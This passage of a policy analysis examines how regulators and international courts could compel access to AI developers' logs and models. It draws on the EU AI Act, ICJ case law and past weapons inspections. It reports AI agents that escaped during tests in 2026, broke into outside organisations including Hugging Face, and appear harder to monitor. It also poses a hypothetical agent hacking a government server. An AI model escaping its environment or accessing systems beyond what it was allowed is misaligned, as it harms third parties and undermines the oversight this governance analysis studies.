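*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) named two of the companies on 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered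 insufficient. On 9 October, Virkkunen had told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked for information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

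By late November, there was no public sign that the Commission had begun an Article 92 evaluation. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, the Future Society and two other non-profit groups were still asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The groups also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. An evaluation could have been under way in secret, since neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires an announcement, but the November questions make it more likely that the Commission was still collecting information.

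Limited staffing may be one reason for the slow pace. Some months before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Independent experts could help, but the office would still have to supervise them and defend their conclusions in court.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The July break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny reports that he argued the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service.

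An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why Europe would want the power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants it. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and an accidental escape is neither in the ordinary sense. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this probably doesn't help the Commission, because a break-in at another company doesn't fit well with the Act's definition of such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

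The Commission has a safer argument based on the models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes. The Commission can therefore ask whether each company's security, monitoring and incident reporting are adequate for those models. A failure during an internal test is evidence about those practices even if the Act doesn't cover the test. This argument would justify many of the questions sent so far, but it would be a weaker basis for demanding the weights of an unreleased model.

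The Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Under its recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model should not be treated as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that runs part of a public chatbot might therefore be covered, but one that only helps the company's researchers build the next model probably isn't. On a broader reading, internal use triggers the Act unless the model is used solely for scientific research and development, but no court has settled the question.

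The gap is only partial, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission may therefore learn that a model exists some time before it can clearly demand to test it.

### Offices in California and companies that leave

The Commission cannot send inspectors into an AI company's offices in San Francisco without American consent. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and access to models, and do not give it a right to enter premises even in Europe. According to Mondaq, a later addition to the Act, Article 75a, lets it inspect providers' premises and interview people, but only in cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own model. The Commission could inspect a Dublin office in such a case, but the engineers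 and servers that matter most may be in America.

An interim ruling under a different law suggests that a company operating in Europe can't avoid a request for files just by storing them elsewhere. In a 2024 foreign subsidies case, the Commission raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded the emails of certain employees in China. Nuctech objected that the data was on Chinese servers and that handing it over could break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

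An Article 92 evaluation can also be done without a visit. A provider in California can give evaluators in Brussels remote access, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to do so. The US government could still forbid American companies to share weights or internal records with foreign regulators, as China did with audit work papers. The companies would then face penalties from both the EU and the US, and the outcome would depend on how much each government wanted the European market to stay open to them.

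The Commission has much less power over a developer that never sells in the EU. The Act covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the duties on general-purpose models, and the access that goes with them, apply only to models placed on the EU market. A Chinese company that sells only at home, or a state laboratory that builds models for its own army, would have no reason to answer a request from the Commission.

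A provider can also leave the EU market, but the Commission could still fine it for its conduct while selling there, for up to five years after that conduct ended. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend it further. Once its decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. In practice it would have to find money or property in Europe, because American courts do not normally enforce another government's fines. It would also have little means of compelling new access to the model, since the penalty for refusing is weakest against a company with no business or assets left in the EU.

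Leaving a market entirely would cost a large developer a lot of revenue, so a partial withdrawal is more likely. In 2024 Meta withheld a planned multimodal model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but continued to offer other products there. A developer could similarly keep its most capable model out of the EU, using it internally or selling it only in America, and give the Commission full access to an older model it sells in Europe.

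## What international courts and the Security Council can order

Conditions on market access help a government only if the company wants to sell in its market. A smaller country might turn to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states and can issue binding orders. Those orders can require a state to admit outsiders, as in 2024, when the Court ordered Israel to let UN investigators into Gaza. Companies can't be parties to its cases, so any order about an AI developer would have to go to the host state. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

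### How a state agrees to be sued

Two states can send a single dispute to the ICJ by special agreement, as France and Turkey did when they took the *Lotus* case to its predecessor. A state can also make a declaration under Article 36 of the Court's Statute, accepting in advance that any other state with such a declaration may sue it. Fewer than 80 states have one in force, many with exceptions.

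Neither the United States nor China is among them. The United States made a declaration in 1946 but withdrew it in 1985, after the Court decided it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. The People's Republic of China announced in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration of the previous Chinese government, and it has never made its own.

The remaining route is a compromissory clause, a treaty article that sends disputes about the treaty to a named court. Some of these clauses are slow. The ICJ's order in *Application of the Convention against Torture* (2023) quotes the torture convention's clause, which requires states to try to negotiate before either can ask for arbitration. If they have not agreed on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either can go to the ICJ. In that case, the Netherlands formally notified Syria of the dispute in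 September 2020, and Canada and the Netherlands filed against Syria in June 2023. The Genocide Convention has a simpler clause that lets a state go straight to the Court.

The United States and China have opted out of the court clauses in these two conventions, so nobody can sue them under either convention without their specific consent. Some older clauses still bind the United States, including those in its 1950s commercial treaties with Japan and Germany.

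Under an AI treaty with a clause of this kind, even countries that an AI agent had not harmed might be able to sue. The Gambia, which had no direct connection to the killing of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, sued Myanmar over it in 2019. The ICJ ruled in 2022 that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). If an AI treaty created shared duties like these, any party could sue a host state that turned inspectors away.

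### What the Court can do to get evidence

Article 41 of the Statute lets the Court order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. States long disagreed about whether they had to obey these orders. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, and Arizona executed him the same day. In its 2001 judgment the Court held that provisional measures are binding and that the United States had breached the 1999 order.

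To get such an order, the applicant must show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that the measures are linked to those rights. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. The applicant does not yet have to prove that the other state broke the treaty. The risk would be fairly easy to show if an AI developer were about to delete its logs.

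Article 50 also lets the Court ask any person or organisation to investigate a question or give an expert opinion. The Court used this power in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, which arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. It sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to test whether lookouts would have noticed someone laying the mines. The experts concluded that the lookouts must have noticed, and this helped persuade the Court in 1949 that Albania had known about the minefield.

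The judges can also visit a site. In April 1997, on the ICJ's first site visit, they spent four days along the Danube, where Hungary and Slovakia disagreed about the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams. Both governments had invited the judges and had representatives explain the works to them, so the visit helped them understand the project but would not have been much use for finding anything either side wanted to hide.

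In each case the host government had agreed to the visit. Under Article 44, the Court has to go through the government concerned to collect evidence on the spot. It can also ask a state for documents, but if the state refuses, the Statute provides only that the Court shall take formal note of the refusal.

### Two orders about access

Canada and the Netherlands asked the Court for something close to a prison inspection regime, in which Syria would open all its official and unofficial places of detention to independent monitors and medical staff. They also asked the Court to order Syria to release people it held arbitrarily, disclose burial sites and report every six months. Syria did not attend the hearing but sent a letter arguing that the applicants had given no specific evidence of torture.

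On 16 November 2023 the ICJ ordered Syria, by thirteen votes to two, to prevent torture and to preserve evidence about it. The Court did not order the requested monitors or require Syria to report back. It gave little explanation, noting that the measures it orders need not be identical to those requested. Syria Direct reported that the order disappointed advocates.

In the case over Gaza, South Africa asked in May 2024 for access for aid officials, investigators and journalists (United Nations, 2024). The Court's order of 24 May was narrower than the request but much stronger than the Syria order. Israel had to ensure "unimpeded access" to Gaza for any body with a UN mandate to investigate allegations of genocide, but not for journalists (ICJ, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2024). The vote was again thirteen to two, and Israel had a month to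 report on what it had done.

The Court described access to Gaza as a way to preserve evidence. In the Syrian case, the applicants had asked for monitors mainly to protect detainees, and the Court found that only some of their requests, such as those to prevent torture and preserve evidence, were linked to the rights they claimed. Prison visits are also covered by an optional protocol to the torture convention. Syria had never joined the protocol, and the judges may have been reluctant to impose visits by interim order when Syria had declined to accept them by treaty.

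Timing probably mattered as well. South Africa asked for access for fact-finding missions when it filed its case in December 2023, but the Court's first order, in January 2024, required Israel to preserve evidence and not to admit such missions. The Court added access four months later, after conditions in Gaza had become much worse. The Gambia had also asked for UN investigators to be let into Myanmar, and the Court's 2020 order did not require that either. The Gaza order is therefore an exception. A state that wanted access to an AI developer's logs should expect to get an order to preserve them first.

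Israel did not let the UN's commission of inquiry into Gaza, so the commission had to work from outside. On the day of the access order, South Africa's foreign ministry said it would ask the Security Council to have the measure implemented, according to Yeni Şafak's *South Africa welcomes ICJ ruling to halt Rafah offensive*. In August 2026 South Africa was still complaining to the Court, now with a full dossier on Israel's non-compliance, which El Balad's *جنوب إفريقيا تلاحق إسرائيل قضائيا* describes. Israel denies genocide, and its foreign ministry calls the case propaganda. Israel objected to the Court's jurisdiction in its written defence of March 2026. The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case* reports that the written stage will continue until May 2029, which is five years after the access order.

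Syria's prisons opened because rebels overthrew President Bashar Assad in December 2024, not because of anything the Court did. UN investigators whom his government had kept out for years entered the country that month. By April 2026 a court in Damascus was trying a former security chief in public, according to AP's *Syrian sentenced to 26 years in prison by Dutch court* (2026).

A state that wins in the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment under Article 94 of the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers provisional measures. A permanent member can veto action even on a final judgment. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

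### When a state keeps the evidence

A court that cannot obtain evidence can still count its absence against the state that withheld it. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide. It also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to preserve evidence.

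The Court took into account that Myanmar had kept UN investigators out. Where Myanmar controlled the relevant information, denied access or failed to investigate properly, the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). This approach comes from *Corfu Channel*, where Britain could not collect evidence on Albanian territory. The burden of proof stayed with The Gambia, which needed "fully conclusive" evidence and had to show that genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation for what Myanmar's forces had done. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had argued before the judgment that these tests were designed to make findings of genocidal intent rare. The six dissenting judges thought the majority had diluted the tests.

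The judges also had a lot of other evidence. More than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, where investigators could interview them, and satellites had photographed the burned villages. If an AI agent hacked a government, the government's own server records would show what the agent did there. But the government would have little independent evidence of what instructions the agent was following or when the company noticed, and a court can't infer much from a missing log if it has no idea what the log might contain.

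The ICJ does not always hold secrecy against a state. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to give the Court certain orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A government that withheld an AI company's records on national security grounds would cite that precedent.

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to "furnish all necessary facilities" for the court's investigations. If a state refuses, the court can draw an adverse inference, which means it may accept the applicant's version of the facts. It can also find the refusal a separate breach of the convention.

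In *Shamayev* (2005), the court found that Russia had breached Article 38 by stopping a delegation of the court's judges from visiting Chechen prisoners. In *Janowiec* (2013), it found that Russia had breached the article again by withholding a classified decision to close its investigation into the Katyn massacre of 1940. The judges accepted that a state may have security reasons for secrecy, but they wanted a domestic court to have properly examined those reasons.

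Adverse inferences had the greatest effect in *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014). Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri said that the US Central Intelligence Agency had held and tortured him at a secret prison in Poland. He was by then in American custody at Guantanamo Bay, and Poland would not give the court the documents it asked for. The judges drew inferences from that refusal, established the other facts from flight records, expert testimony and published reports, and ruled against Poland without ever seeing the documents. Poland paid al-Nashiri compensation.

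Article 38 applies to 46 European states, including Britain and France, which have AI developers. It does not apply to the United States or China, and Russia left the system in 2022. The applicant also needs a human rights complaint against the state that holds the evidence. A patient whose medical records an AI agent had stolen might have one, but it would be difficult to bring if the company and the patient were in different countries.

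### Inspections ordered by the Security Council

The Security Council can impose inspectors under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that all UN members must carry out. The Charter normally keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council used its power to impose inspectors most fully against Iraq.

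Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It had 15 days to declare what it had and where. A new UN Special Commission could then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. A second resolution that August specified that inspectors could see any area, facility, record or vehicle they wished.

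Iraq's obstruction of these inspectors eventually led the Council to pass Resolution 1441, unanimously, in November 2002. It offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and gave inspectors some of the widest powers that any state has faced in peacetime:

- They could enter any site immediately, including underground facilities and presidential palaces.
- They could interview anyone in private, with no Iraqi official present, and could take witnesses and their families abroad to talk.
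- They could freeze a site by stopping all movement in and out, on the ground or in the air.
- They could take documents and equipment out of the country, and Iraq could not search their baggage.
- They chose their own teams, so Iraq could not reject an individual inspector.

Iraq had none of the delays or managed access that protect a state during a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Private interviews and a freeze on the company's servers would be very useful to an investigator of an AI incident. But no company whose model weights fit on a few hard drives would accept inspectors' right to leave with unsearched baggage, so a mandate for AI would have to drop it.

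The Council could do this because Iraq was in a weaker position than most suspected violators. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost the war, it was under sanctions, and it had formally accepted Resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire. No permanent member was willing to use a veto to protect it.

A permanent member can veto an inspection even when it is the target. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, or of an ally's. The Council could still order an inspection in a state that no permanent member protects, but as of late 2026 no such state hosts a leading AI developer.

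### A hypothetical claim for an AI developer's logs

Suppose, in a hypothetical case resembling the Medicare breach, that a private company's AI agent breaks into a government server in another country and copies unpublished data. The company reports the break-in months later and offers a summary. The injured state wants the agent's full logs and the company's internal messages about the incident. The host state says the request is a matter for the company, and the company declines.

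The ICJ is the obvious international court, but the injured state can sue only the host state. The United States and China have no declarations in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. If either is the host, the Court's rules allow the injured state to file an application anyway and invite the host to accept jurisdiction for that case, but the case cannot proceed unless the host agrees. Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada are easier to sue in principle because they have declarations in force, though with exceptions. Australia, for example, could not use the British or Canadian declarations, because both exclude disputes with other members of the Commonwealth.

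No AI treaty fills the gap, so the injured state would look to treaties on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, to which the United States belongs, sends a dispute to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime has a clause like the one in the torture convention, but states can opt out of it, and the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Both treaties mainly cover intentional crimes. If nobody at the company meant the agent to break in, the host state may have no crime to prosecute.

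If the host state has accepted jurisdiction, the injured state would probably argue that the host failed to prevent harm, not that it carried out the break-in itself, because a private company's acts do not normally count as the state's. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, the Court described a duty to use all available means to prevent significant environmental damage to another state. That duty includes supervising private companies.

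*Pulp Mills* helps the injured state because it requires active supervision, whereas *Corfu Channel* depends on what the host state knew. After the break-ins of July 2026, a government that hosts AI developers could hardly claim that it did not know of the risk. A host state that has no federal regulator and does not require companies to report incidents would have some trouble showing that it had used all available means.

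The host state would have several good answers. *Pulp Mills* concerned the environment. The Court applied the same duty to climate change in a 2025 advisory opinion but has never applied it to computer networks. Governments disagree about whether such a duty exists for networks. France, Germany and Japan have said that states must not knowingly let their territory be used for harmful cyber operations, while the United States treats this as a voluntary norm. The host could also argue that copying some unpublished statistics is not "significant" harm, though that argument would be weaker if the agent had shut down a hospital.

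Even a state that wins its case might not get the logs. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly about the factory, but it treated that finding as a sufficient remedy, and the factory kept operating. An interim order to preserve the logs seems achievable if the Court has jurisdiction, since the company could delete them at any time. To order the company to open them to outsiders, the Court would have to go further than it did in Syria. It also couldn't name a UN investigative body, as it did for Gaza, because none has a mandate to investigate AI incidents.

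Any order would also depend on the host state's own law to take effect. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions and death sentences of 51 Mexicans whom it had not informed of their consular rights. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts could not enforce the judgment without legislation from Congress. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. An AI company could likewise argue that American courts cannot enforce an ICJ order to open its logs without such legislation.

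The claim therefore fails against the United States or China, because no international court has jurisdiction to hear it. If the host state has accepted jurisdiction, the claimant could get an order to preserve the logs, but the duty, the seriousness of the harm and the remedy would still be in doubt.

If the company is in California, the injured state would probably do better to sue it there. Foreign governments can bring civil claims in American courts, and if a claim survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed, the plaintiff has a right to demand relevant documents. The federal rules also let a plaintiff ask to enter and inspect the other side's property. If the injured state sues at home instead, another American law lets a federal judge order a company to produce documents for use in the foreign court. The judge can refuse, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. A parliamentary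 inquiry like the Australian Senate's probably would not qualify for this help, because it is not a court or tribunal.

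## States that refused inspectors, and what followed

A state that has promised to admit inspectors can still keep them out. North Korea expelled them, Iraq let them work but obstructed them for years, Iran has reduced their access in stages, and Russia suspended a treaty but promised to keep to its limits. Even Australia, which had invited UN prison inspectors, could not get them into every facility.

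### North Korea expels its inspectors

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Inspections began the next month and went fairly smoothly at first, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Then the IAEA found that its analysis of the nuclear waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared, which suggested that the country had made some without declaring it. Inspectors asked to take samples at two sites that appeared to hold waste. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military.

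In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, its procedure for visiting places outside the agreed points. North Korea refused again, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. According to a United Nations document, a North Korean minister told the agency that September that the dispute was political and that it should not insist on inspection alone.

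North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 and let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals, but little else. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency needed to know whether this fuel was the reactor's first core, as North Korea claimed, because an earlier core could have been the source of hidden plutonium. The way North Korea removed the fuel destroyed the evidence that could have settled the question. The Board cut off most technical aid, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA, though the agency considered the safeguards agreement still binding.

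A deal with the United States ended the crisis that October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors and fuel oil. IAEA staff lived at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze. They never got the access they needed to check the original declaration, a job the agency estimated would take three to four years.

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced the end of the freeze, and by the end of the month it had cut the agency's seals and ordered the inspectors out. It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

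Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal that traded aid for a freeze. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told them to leave, and they were gone two days later, according to the IAEA (2009). A diplomat told AP (2009) that the expulsion reflected anger at the Security Council's criticism of a missile launch. The inspectors have not been back, and the agency now monitors the country from outside. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that North Korea had been enlarging an enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* reports.

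### Iraq obstructs, and accuses inspectors of spying

The ceasefire terms of 1991 obliged Iraq to open its sites to the IAEA and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq accepted the terms but then obstructed individual inspections. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand over documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In July 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks without being let in, and another team that later entered found nothing of interest.

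UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq hid its biological weapons until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. The government feared what he would reveal and handed over more than half a million pages of documents about its weapons programmes.

Iraq defended its obstruction as a matter of sovereignty and accused American inspectors of spying. It expelled the Americans in November 1997 but let them return about a week later, after Russia mediated. In October 1998 it ended all cooperation, then backed down under the threat of air strikes. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not fully cooperating. He withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

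The charge of spying had a basis in fact. In January 1999 American officials confirmed that the United States had helped UNSCOM intercept the radio messages that Iraqi security services used to coordinate hiding weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which helped the inspections but also gave Washington intelligence on the people around Saddam Hussein.

Gellman (1999) then reported a second, much more damaging operation. UNSCOM had placed cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites, and by the late 1990s its monitoring system covered more than 300 of them. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996 the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that American technicians installed and maintained. Some of these technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications.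 The Americans did not tell UNSCOM's chairman.

Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous US officials, and the US government never publicly confirmed this second operation. Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, doubted it was possible, because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the reported operation sought information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. If Gellman's account is right, Iraq's complaint was at least partly true, although Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years before anyone built the relay stations.

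France wanted a new system that did not rely on officials loaned by governments, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. UNSCOM's successor, which the Security Council created in December 1999, employed its inspectors as UN staff. It still accepted intelligence from governments but said it would give them none in return. These reforms reduced the risk of spying but could not remove it, because someone still had to build the inspectors' equipment. The problem would be harder for an AI inspectorate, because much of its monitoring would probably run on software and chips from the United States or China.

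Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while American forces gathered for an invasion, and visited about 400 sites in less than four months. They found some banned missiles, which they began to destroy, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Its search teams later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had let some doubt persist partly to deter Iran.

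### Iran reduces access in stages

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to let the IAEA check all its declared nuclear material. In 2003 Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which also gives inspectors access to undeclared locations. Iran never ratified the protocol and has applied it only provisionally, which made it the easiest of its inspection commitments to abandon.

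Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 to put pressure on the United States, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions. The IAEA immediately lost access to undeclared locations and to workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. At the same time, Iran stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls a breach of a legal obligation. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised it, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. This was arguably lawful, because the safeguards agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors, but the agency lost people who knew the enrichment plants well.

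On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which says the safeguards agreement does not allow suspension.

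Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in Cairo that September. Later that month, UN sanctions returned after Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran had broken the 2015 deal. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Even so, by November inspectors had been back to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran (IAEA, 2025). Then the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

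The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA does not know where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has never established the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, because the 2025 attacks began before inspectors could make their planned visit.

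The IAEA Board had put off a formal report to the Security Council for more than a year to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026 it voted to send one, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three against. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four countries behind the resolution argued that waiting had brought no improvement. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the report imposes no sanctions by itself and that Russia and China could veto new ones.

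Iran says it cannot open sites that its enemies have bombed and still threaten. By late November, its nuclear chief was saying that the IAEA could not demand access until it condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*. The danger is real, and the IAEA itself stopped work during the bombing. Iran may also fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. But the argument is weaker for the sites that the 2025 attacks left undamaged, which Iran opened that autumn and has since mostly closed again. Four Western governments, citing Grossi, also said in November that no technical obstacle prevented visits even to the damaged sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

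Inspections can continue during a war, as they did in Ukraine. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna noted that the IAEA did enough work in Ukraine in 2025 to reach its annual conclusion about the country's nuclear material. The Ukrainian government wanted the inspectors there, which probably mattered more than the danger.

### Russia suspends New START

The United States and Russia paused their New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

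Russia promised to keep within New START's limits but ended inspections and stopped sharing data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and blocking Russian inspections, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. This was close to the reciprocity that had kept the system going for twelve years. It did not persuade Russia to resume inspections and data sharing, since Russia had already decided it could do without the information.

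American satellites could still count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they could not replace the inspectors' warhead counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes successive US government reports that found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. In the 2024 report, the government was less certain about warheads and judged that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number. Without inspections, the United States could be fairly confident that Russia had not committed a large violation, but it could not rule out a small one.

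One critic told RFE/RL that the United States should not have kept to the limits without insisting that inspections resume. Insisting might have put pressure on Russia, but it could also have ended the limits three years earlier. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with inspections still suspended and no negotiations on a replacement.

### Prisons, and two Australian states

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture inspects prisons, police cells and psychiatric wards. A state that joins the optional protocol to the torture convention agrees in advance to let the subcommittee visit any place where the state holds people and interview detainees in private. The subcommittee cannot impose fines or other sanctions. It normally works confidentially, so publicly suspending a visit is one of the few ways it can pressure a government.

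The subcommittee has done this at least four times. In Azerbaijan in 2014, officials kept its delegation out of several places of detention. The government let the delegation back the next April and gave it full access. In Ukraine in 2016, the security service refused to open some of its buildings, where the delegation suspected it was holding people secretly. The service denied having secret prisons. Ukraine let the subcommittee finish its visit that September, but by then the government had had more than three months to prepare, and the subcommittee reported that some rooms seemed to have been cleared to hide their earlier use.

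Rwanda and Australia did not relent. The subcommittee suspended its Rwandan visit in October 2017 because officials had blocked access to some places and it feared reprisals against the prisoners it interviewed. The government denied obstructing the visit, and the subcommittee abandoned it in 2018.

Australia joined the protocol in 2017. When a delegation from the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture arrived in October 2022, New South Wales would not admit it to the state's prisons, saying that an independent state inspector already checked them. Queensland let it into prisons but kept it out of mental health wards, citing state privacy law. The delegation also did not get all the documents it asked for, according to the Subcommittee's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022).

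The federal government wanted the visit to go ahead, and the subcommittee said the government had cooperated well. Australia was still responsible for access in its states, because the protocol applies to every part of a federal country. Dawn's *UN panel terminates visit to Australia* (2023) reports that the subcommittee ended the visit in February 2023 because two states still had not guaranteed unrestricted access. Queensland passed a law later that year to let the subcommittee in.

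The federal parliament could probably have overridden the states by law, because the Australian constitution gives it wide powers to carry out treaties, but it had not done so in the five years after Australia joined the protocol. A government that signed an AI inspection treaty without passing a law like the American act on chemical inspections could have the same problem with its companies.

### The ordinary record

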